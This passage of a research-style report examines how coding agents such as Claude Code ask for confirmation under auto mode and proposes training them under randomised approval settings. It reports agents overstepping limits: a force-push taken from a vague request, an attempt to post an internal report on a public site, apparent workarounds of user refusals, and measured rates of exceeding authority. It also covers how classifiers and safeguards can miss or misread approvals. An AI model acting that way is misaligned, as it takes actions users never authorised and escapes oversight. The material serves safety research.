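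In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user might say "Clean up the PR", referring to a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and Claude might then try a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier wrongly accepts the request for a cleanup as permission for the force-push.

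A confirmation request from the agent would help most in these cases. Only the user knows whether they meant "clean up" to include overwriting the history. The agent could ask, but the classifier has to infer the answer from what the user has already said.

### What a block tells the agent

In Manual mode, a user who refuses an action can explain why. In auto mode, the agent learns that an action was blocked from the result of its command, which usually names the rule the action matched. Anthropic instructs Claude to look for a safer way to do the task and not to work around the block. Claude can also ask the user for permission. The user sees a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list so that Claude may try it again. After repeated blocks, the permission prompts return, as the first section described.

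Anthropic reports an example from its own staff in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. Claude should have consulted the user itself, without the classifier having to intervene.

Non-interactive runs have no user to ask for approval. According to the engineering post, Claude Code ended such a run once the number of blocked actions reached the limit. Anthropic has since changed this so that, unless the user has set up another way to answer prompts, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. The agent can then get many refusals and still have to decide whether the task is worth finishing without the blocked step.

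A blocked agent also has to judge how much to give up. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals, but the researchers note that it may only have found a legitimate alternative. A refusal to let an agent read a password file could mean "don't open that file" or "don't do anything that needs my password", and the agent can't tell which from the refusal alone.

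The classifier can block the deletion of a branch the user never named, but it can't determine which branch the user wanted to delete. Auto mode therefore replaces part of what confirmation does and very little of what clarification does.

The classifier may also fail to recognize an approval given in conversation. To clear a block, the user's message has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch of a force-push, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. In the version described in the engineering post, the classifier doesn't receive Claude's messages, so that Claude can't persuade it to make a bad decision. If Claude asks, "May I force-push to the release branch?" and the user replies "Yes", the classifier might receive only the "Yes". An agent that understood this would ask the user to name the branch in the reply.

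Some other Claude Code settings determine whether the agent waits for the user at all. Until July 2026, the dialog for Claude's questions continued automatically by default if the user didn't respond. It now waits unless the user sets a time limit. A newer option denies any action that would otherwise wait for a permission prompt and lets the agent carry on. In auto mode, the prompt for one class of very dangerous deletions shows a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the deletion if the user doesn't respond in time.

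### How often Claude asks real users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how Claude worked with real users, mostly between October 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

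New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the work between the user's message and Claude's next stop. If Anthropic counted interruptions and Claude's questions in the same way, the questions must also have been fairly common, and more common than the 1–2% in the coding sessions that King and Flanigan cite. The two studies may define a request for clarification differently, so the gap doesn't show that Claude asks more than other agents.

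Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for its own stops in a sample of 500,000 turns. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation before acting | 11% |

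The last row probably counts Claude's own requests, since a permission prompt from the harness interrupts a turn without ending it. Confirmation was therefore a small part of the model's behaviour. Users were still approving most risky actions through the harness at that time, so Claude had little need to ask as well, and the low share isn't evidence that training had weakened confirmation.

New users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, so Anthropic concludes that they moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something went wrong. The survey by Salerno and colleagues fits this account, since 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents as they work. However, people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more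 from the start, and may give it harder tasks that need more correction.

Approving every step is also less common when the work is complex. Across products built on Anthropic's models more broadly, humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

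### Whether this counts against a loss of asking

The study is good evidence against the strongest version of the concern, that agents trained largely on autonomous tasks stop consulting people. A commercial coding agent asked real users questions, and it asked more when the task was harder. An agent that had stopped asking, or that asked at random, wouldn't show that pattern.

The result is much weaker evidence that autonomous training does no harm. Anthropic states that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when tasks are ambiguous, so the result reflects the combined effect of that training and the rest of Claude's training. The published figures could look the same if training on autonomous tasks had halved Claude's tendency to ask and other training had restored most of it. They could also look the same if Claude had once asked twice as often on every kind of task, because the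 ratio between its rates of asking on hard and easy tasks would not have changed.

The figures also do not show whether Claude asked the right questions. Anthropic warns that Claude may have stopped at the wrong moments or asked unnecessarily, and that features such as Plan mode may have affected the results. The study does not count how often Claude guessed when it should have asked, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured with their shortened bug reports.

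Another limitation is that Anthropic published the study in February 2026, a month before it released auto mode. The data come from a product that by default involved the user at every step, whereas auto mode, as noted earlier, discourages clarifying questions. Claude may ask much less under the new default even if its weights haven't changed. Anthropic has published no comparable figures for auto mode.

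### Two conclusions about training

Training agents for approval by hand is therefore no longer worth much effort, because manual mode is no longer the default and many users had already found ways around it. A faithful simulation of it would also teach an agent very little. If each of eight attempts at a task included one request and the simulated user approved 97% of requests, all eight would be approved 78% of the time, and in those cases GRPO would have no refusals to learn from. The agent could even learn to treat asking as a formality.

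The opposite conclusion is that the agent's own decision to ask matters more as approval prompts disappear. Auto mode's classifier checks many of the commands that used to prompt the user, but nobody reviews ordinary edits inside the project beforehand, and an agent that misunderstands a request can make a hundred harmless-looking edits. The quarter of sessions that started with prompts bypassed usually had no classifier either, so almost the only protection was the model's willingness to stop and ask, and a user was often there to answer.

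This second argument assumes that users would respond well to the questions that remain. People might read each question more carefully if there were fewer of them, and the way they treat plans offers some support for that. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a less encouraging experiment, in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. One group wrote rules in advance for what the agent could do, could never do or had to ask about. These participants saw fewer prompts about actions that went too far, but they approved more of those actions. They had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that the agent carried out under the rules.

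The participants also put off decisions they could have made in advance. For actions involving private data, 23 of 35 chose "ask" and ten chose "never", although "never" would have blocked every excessive action of this kind without stopping any necessary one. The group that approved each action let through fewer excessive actions than the group with rules. That result makes it harder to dismiss human approval because of Anthropic's tester study, where reviewers performed very badly.

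The second conclusion is still the stronger one if it is limited to questions that the classifier can't answer, such as which branch the user meant or whether "clean up" includes rewriting the shared history. People did poorly when they had to judge a raw command in the middle of a task, so an agent gains little by learning to request approval for every command. The median turn in Anthropic's study lasted about 45 seconds, so the user was probably still nearby when Claude stopped. But the longest turns had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, and a question near the start of one could leave the agent idle for a long time until the user came back.

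If Claude Code's training could match only one setting, the natural choice would now be the interactive form of auto mode, in which a classifier blocks some actions and a person can answer questions but may be away. An ordinary autonomous episode resembles this mode only in cases where the user never replies, and it usually has no classifier. A simulation of Manual mode includes the person, but the agent asks them to approve far too many actions.

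## The proposal to vary approval settings across training episodes

Training an agent for only one approval setting is risky when Anthropic can change Claude Code's default within a year. A developer could instead vary the setting between episodes, so the agent has to work out which rules apply and who can answer. This might teach it to consult people at the right moments, depending on details such as how the reward treats a refusal.

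### Drawing a setting for each episode

Before each task, the training software would draw four things:

- the approval setting, meaning which actions need permission and whether a user, a reviewing model or a fixed rule grants it
- the user's availability (present throughout, present only at the start, or absent)
- the delay before the user replies, from seconds to hours on a simulated clock
- the chance that the user refuses a request

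Existing products offer many approval settings that training episodes could copy. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 15 production systems that pause an agent so that a person can decide. Some let users mark each kind of action as "allow", "ask" or "deny". With ten kinds of action, those three options alone give 59,049 possible policies.

The software should draw the approval setting independently of the task. If database tasks always came with a user and bug fixes never did, the agent could learn to ask for approval on database tasks rather than when a user is present. All the attempts that GRPO compares should also share one setting. Otherwise an attempt could score higher than the others in its group merely because it had a user.

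In some episodes the prompt would include the approval setting, as OpenAI gives GPT-5.4 its confirmation policy as text. In others the agent would infer the setting from cues, such as whether it has a tool for asking questions or how quickly the user last replied. The setting should sometimes change partway through an episode, since users of real products switch modes while the agent is working.

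A simple reward would combine three terms:

reward = finished task − *P* × unapproved actions − *c* × needless questions

An action is unapproved if the setting required permission and the agent didn't have it. A question is needless if the agent could have found the answer in the instruction or the files, or if the agent is asking for confirmation that the setting doesn't require. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that earlier methods for training agents to ask clarifying questions typically assume a fixed cost to the user, whereas their method lets users set the cost. The software could likewise draw *c* for each episode and tell the agent, for example, that the user is in a meeting.

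Suppose the user refuses to let the agent delete a table, but the software still gives 1 for deleting it and 0 for leaving it in place. Stopping earns 0 and deleting the table anyway earns 1 − *P* after the penalty, so the agent does better by overriding the user unless *P* is greater than 1. A better solution than raising *P* is to treat the untouched table as the correct outcome after a refusal. Stopping then earns 1, and even a small penalty makes obeying the better choice.

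Simulated users should also refuse more often than real ones. With one request per attempt and a 97% approval rate, 78% of groups of eight attempts contain no refusal (see the previous section). At an 80% approval rate, only 17% contain none. Each refusal should have a reason that the user knows from the start, such as an audit that still needs the table, because random refusals could teach an agent to respect a refusal but not to anticipate one.

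### One deletion under four settings

Suppose the instruction is "Delete the old order tables." The database contains `orders_2021`, `orders_2022` and `orders_old`. The user means the two tables with years in their names, because the billing program still reads `orders_old`.

| Setting | What the agent should do | What would lose reward |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action, with a user who replies in seconds | Ask which tables the user means, then issue the deletions and let the harness show its prompts | Asking "Shall I go ahead?" just before the harness asks the same thing |
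| A written policy to confirm deletions of data without a backup, with a user present and no prompts from the harness | Ask which tables, delete `orders_2021`, which has a backup, and request approval for `orders_2022`, which doesn't | Deleting `orders_2022` without a "yes", or requesting approval for `orders_2021` |
| Automated review, with a user who is away for two hours | Ask which tables, continue with the rest of the job, and delete the tables once the user has named them | Guessing, or emptying a table after the reviewer has blocked its deletion |
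| Nobody available, and a rule against irreversible changes | Find out which programs read each table, write a deletion script for later review and report back | Running the script, or asking a question and stopping there |

A clarifying question is useful whenever a user will eventually reply, even two hours later. The agent itself should request confirmation only in the written-policy setting. When the user approves each action, the harness already requests confirmation, and under automated review the second model decides whether to allow the action.

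When nobody is available, a scorer that checked only whether the tables were gone would give the careful agent a score of zero. Each combination of task and setting therefore needs its own definition of success, and writing these definitions would probably take more work than adding the simulated user.

### When asking pays

The effect of mixing settings is easiest to see with clarifying questions alone. Suppose the tables are disposable copies that the agent may delete without approval. If the agent guesses which tables the user means, it succeeds 40% of the time. If it asks and a user answers, it succeeds 90% of the time and fails the rest because of other mistakes. If it asks and no user is present, the episode ends and it gets no reward.

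Let *q* be the share of episodes with a user. An agent that can't tell the settings apart earns 0.9*q* on average by always asking and 0.4 by always guessing, so asking pays only if

0.9*q* > 0.4, or *q* > 44%

With a user in half the episodes, the averages are:

| Agent | With a user | Without a user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always asks | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 |
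| Knows the setting and adapts | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

Adding users to half the episodes with no sign that they are present therefore gains only 0.05 over guessing. Telling the agent which setting applies gains another 0.20 and removes the 44% threshold. An agent that knows the setting does best by asking when a user is present, even if that is only one episode in ten, provided it gets enough practice.

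The threshold is approximate because GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation. In large groups where the agent asks in half the attempts, the standard deviation is about 0.48 with a user and 0.40 without one. Dividing by the smaller value slightly magnifies the penalty for unanswered questions and raises the threshold to about 49%.

What happens after an unanswered question has a much larger effect. Suppose the agent can carry on and guess, and the lost time reduces its average reward from 0.40 to 0.35. Asking then increases the average reward if 0.9*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*) > 0.4, which requires a user in just over 9% of episodes. A developer who lets the agent continue after an unanswered question could remove most of the pressure against asking without simulating many more users.

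That change suits clarifying questions about work the user can undo, but the agent shouldn't guess after silence before a real deletion. If the reward subtracts two-thirds of a point for a wrong deletion, guessing has an expected reward of about zero (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.67). With a larger penalty, the expected reward is negative, and the agent does better to leave the tables alone.

### The idea's origin in robotics

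Robotics researchers call this approach domain randomization. *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces it to at least 1997, when Jakobi proposed completely randomizing simulator features that have no basis in reality and slightly randomizing those that do.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used crude computer-generated images to train neural networks to locate objects on a table. They randomly changed the colours and patterns of every surface, the lighting, the camera position and the stray objects on the table. They reasoned that with enough variety, the real world might look like another variation of the simulation. On real photographs, the networks were accurate to about 1.5 cm, and a robot using two of the most reliable ones picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

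Some kinds of variety mattered far more than others. Leaving stray objects out of training raised the average error in cluttered scenes from 1.8 cm to 7.2 cm, while leaving out random image noise made almost no difference. By analogy, training an agent with users who don't reply may matter more than rewording its instructions many times, but the analogy can't prove this.

The analogy is also limited, because the network should give the same position whatever the colour of the table, while an agent should behave differently when the approval setting changes. The training software therefore has to vary both details that the agent should ignore, such as the wording of the prompt or the name of the tool for asking, and details that it should act on, such as who can approve a deletion. If the software varies who can approve but gives the agent no way to tell, the agent can learn only a compromise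 like the 0.45 above. *Not Every User Says It All* used mixed masking rates to hide information that the agent needed, and found no reliable benefit.

### The closest tests with language models

No published experiment seems to have trained one copy of an agent under varied approval settings and another under a single setting, then compared when each copy asks for approval. The closest work is *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, in which the simulated users differ in how they want the agent to consult them.

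Training includes twelve kinds of user. One wants no questions, one answers questions only at the beginning, and one wants at least three questions. Another wants the agent to try first and ask only when it is stuck. The agent loses one point for questioning the user who wants no questions, or for questioning the "only at the beginning" user later. It also loses 0.5 points for each question that would require the user to do extra work, such as inspecting the code.

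On tasks that involve finding the right functions in a codebase, the agent's score for following the user's preference rose from 69% to 89%. The score of a copy rewarded only for finding the functions fell to 57%, although the copy found them about as well. Training with varied users and a reward for respecting their differences therefore taught the agent to follow preferences better, which rewarding success alone did not.

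The result is less informative about *whether* the agent asks. The preference score covers only sessions where the agent asked at least one question, so it leaves out those where the agent correctly asked nothing. The trained agent asked questions on 100% of vague requests. If that figure covers all the kinds of user, the agent also questioned users who wanted no questions.

The researchers kept eight more kinds of user for testing, such as users who wanted questions in Italian, in capital letters, or with a joke. The agent adapted to them better than a copy trained without the preference reward. These tests vary the format of questions, but not who is available or which actions need approval.

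Shen comes closer to testing an unfamiliar permission rule. During training, the agent had one overall limit on requests. In a test on 24 tasks, Shen instead set a separate limit for each account and didn't let the agent transfer unused requests between accounts. The copy trained with a penalty for violations broke these limits to its advantage in 3 of 96 attempts, compared with 75 for the copy trained on work alone and 15 for the untrained model. It also did slightly more work than the untrained model. The effect of the penalty carried over to a rule with a different structure, but the test measured whether the agent obeyed a stated limit, not whether it would ask someone to raise it.

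*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports similar transfer in agents trained to use no more access than a task needs. On a family of tool tasks absent from training, all 440 of the trained agent's episodes were safe, compared with 220 of the original model's. But the researchers chose the best of three training runs for this test. On a routine set of tasks, that run had a safe success rate of 98% and the other two had about 86%, so a developer who trained only once could easily get a weaker agent.

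### Whether simulated users would teach the right habits

An agent could learn to consult simulated users and still handle real ones badly. Phan and colleagues partly address this by training their simulator to reproduce awkward behaviour. The behaviour has to fit the facts of the case, so a simulated user can withhold a detail only if they know it, and the software scores whether the behaviour comes at a natural moment. A developer could apply the same rules to simulated refusals and late replies.

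Some evidence also suggests that training with simulated users can produce agents that satisfy real ones. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* reports a study in which 33 people with programming experience worked with one of three agents on each task. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants judged the number of questions about right in 79%. They gave it a higher overall rating than the untrained model (3.75 against 3.45), although it solved hardly any more problems. They also complained that it asked generic questions and went in circles when they couldn't supply a detail. The second complaint is a good reason to include more simulated users who can't answer the agent's questions.

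Using a language model to judge whether the user would be happy is riskier than using one to play the user. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with simulated users who wanted the agent either to prepare work, suggest it for review or carry it out. The best model, Claude Opus 5, chose the option the user wanted 52.4% of the time. Yet the models judging how much users would trust it gave it 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.60 for seeming competent.

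People reacted more strongly than the judging models when an agent stopped acting as the user wished. In a study with 30 participants, average trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale after such a change, even though the agent's work was still correct. In one scenario, the user tells the agent always to get confirmation before adding anything to the calendar, and on the fourth day it adds a sensible study session without asking. The judging models' scores depended more on the quality of the work than on whether the agent followed the user's wishes. A developer should therefore base the penalty for unapproved actions on the record of commands and replies, not on a model's impression of the user's mood.

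### Cost and conflicting rewards

Simulating the user need not add much computing. If each reply took as much as one of the agent's turns, two replies in a 40-turn episode would add 5%, and the simulated clock could skip over a two-hour delay. Preparing tasks with hidden facts and several correct outcomes, then checking whether each approval covered the action that followed, takes more work.

Software can do some of that checking. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) uses a program, compiled from a written policy, to judge each of the agent's actions and identify the rule behind each verdict. It then uses the verdicts to select and label the agent's own attempts for further training. A small experiment is also affordable. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) trains agents to prefer tools with less access, using about 1,200 prompts in the reinforcement learning stage and a single machine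 with eight GPUs. Varying the settings throughout a commercial training run would cost far more.

The terms of the reward can also conflict. In the experiment with varied users, the agent trained with the full reward avoided burdening users in 76% of sessions and followed their preferences in 89%. The rate of avoiding burden rose to 87% without the preference term, and the rate of following preferences rose to 94% without the burden term. The agent's success at repairing code from complete instructions fell from about 56% to 53%, which may be noise.

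The researchers limit the total reward to between 0 and 1 before calculating advantages, so an attempt that has already failed loses no more reward for annoying the user. Copying this limit would be dangerous, because an agent that had failed its task could then delete tables without approval and receive no further penalty. Penalties for unapproved actions have to remain outside any such limit, so that a failed attempt always earns less reward if the agent also causes damage.

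### Memorised settings and missed users

An agent could memorise a handful of approval settings instead of learning to read them. Tobin and colleagues found that accuracy fell significantly when training used fewer than 1,000 random surface patterns. Even with far more variety, their networks were less accurate on photographs than on simulated images, where the error was 0.3–0.5 cm. Twelve carefully written approval settings would probably be too few. Combining rules for individual actions gives thousands of policies with little effort, but if they all use the same template, the agent may still struggle with a policy written as an ordinary paragraph.

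The agent may also wrongly conclude that nobody is there. In the table-deletion example with users in half the episodes, an agent that recognises the setting correctly with probability *a* earns an average reward of 0.2 + 0.45*a*, which is 0.56 at 80% accuracy. If its accuracy is below 56%, it would earn more by ignoring the cues and always asking.

The mix of training episodes affects how the agent should read an ambiguous cue. If only 10% of episodes have a user, the agent should start from a 90% chance that no user is present. To raise the chance of a user above 44%, a cue would have to be more than seven times as common in episodes with a user as in those without. If half the episodes have a user, the chance starts at 50%, so asking is the better choice even when the cue is uninformative. Language models don't literally do this calculation, but training rewards behaviour that matches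 it.

A developer can make this error less likely by having the harness state in every session whether somebody can reply. Letting the agent continue after an unanswered question also helps, because the agent can then learn from the lack of a reply and loses little by it. Neither measure solves the problem for an agent that disbelieves the harness's statement because it has seen the same statement in simulations.

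### Labelling the episodes instead

An alternative that needs far fewer resources is to keep training episodes autonomous and tell the model so. The prompt might read, "Nobody can answer questions in this session. Choose the most likely meaning and continue." The model would then guess because it was told to, so it may be less likely to learn guessing as a general habit.

The reasoning is the same as in inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training to make the model less likely to show it when it isn't prompted to. Researchers have had some success with this technique against faults such as exploiting flawed tests. But no published test seems to show whether it preserves an agent's habit of asking for clarification or confirmation. Golubev and colleagues' coding environment already included an instruction not to ask questions, but they didn't compare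 training with and without it.

A label adds only one or two sentences to each episode, so it is worth trying before building thousands of tasks with simulated users. But at best it preserves the habits the model already has. It gives the agent no practice in continuing with other work while it waits, accepting a refusal or following an unfamiliar confirmation policy. Its benefit also depends on the label being worded differently from the product's instructions. Some coding products tell the agent to keep going without stopping, which may bring back the behaviour that the label was meant to contain.

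### Leaving approval to the harness

The harness can protect the tables regardless of what the agent has learned. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a system that blocks any call that would change data until the agent has met the policy's conditions, including user consent where required. For irreversible actions, a developer should want such a block even if training with varied settings works well, because a trained habit will sometimes fail.

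When an action is blocked, a person still has to make a good decision about it. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt and 24% when they saw one designed to explain the consequences. A plain log with the same facts lowered unsafe approvals to 33%, so most of the improvement came from the added information. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%, so the better prompt may also have made people slightly too cautious.

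An agent that requests approval well can supply much of this information by explaining what the command will erase and whether a backup exists. Neither the harness nor auto mode's classifier can work out which tables the user meant. Enforcement and training therefore serve different purposes, and the strongest case for varied settings is that they could teach the agent to ask questions and give explanations that the harness can't produce.

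The harness and the reward can also interfere with each other. If the harness blocks every unapproved deletion during training and the reward ignores the attempt, the agent may learn to try all actions and see which ones succeed. That habit would be dangerous in a product with weaker blocks. The reward should therefore count a blocked attempt as a violation, though perhaps a smaller one, whenever the agent knew it needed permission.

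### Testing on settings the agent has never seen

The before-and-after test outlined earlier compares an original model with two copies, one trained in autonomous episodes and one trained with a simulated user. A test of this proposal would add two more copies, one trained in autonomous episodes with an honest label and one trained under varied approval settings.

Researchers should repeat each kind of training at least three times, because results in the least-privilege experiment varied by 12 points between runs. They should then test every trained copy, along with the original model, under approval settings that did not appear in training. For example, two people might have to approve each deletion, an approval might expire after ten minutes, or a colleague might have authority over one database but not another.

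The test environment has to leave the wrong action technically possible, or it measures the harness instead of the agent. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that does this. It includes a simulated user who speaks only when the agent makes contact, and who refuses proposals outside the agent's authority without volunteering what the limits are. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2%. The rate was 14.0% when the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% otherwise. This doesn't show that consulting prevented violations, because agents that consult may be more careful or may have had easier tasks. Comparing copies of one model with different training would help to separate those explanations.

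Each case should come in two versions, as in the train-ticket test suggested for OpenAI's models. Here the versions would differ only in whether the agent already has approval, as they do in one of the tests in *DelegationBench* (2026). An agent would pass only if it waited when it lacked approval and acted when it had it. With 400 pairs and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points. *DelegationBench* also varies whether the model asks through a tool or through a special type of reply. The new test should do the same, so that familiarity with one tool isn't mistaken for good judgement about when to ask.

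Researchers should report completed tasks, unapproved actions and needless questions separately, because in a single average a rise in one could mask a fall in another. If the copy trained under varied settings did better only on those settings, it would have memorised them. If the labelled copy did as well on unfamiliar settings, the simulated users would not have been worth including. And if the copy from ordinary autonomous episodes still passed as many pairs as the original model, autonomous training would not have removed the habit that varied settings are meant to restore.
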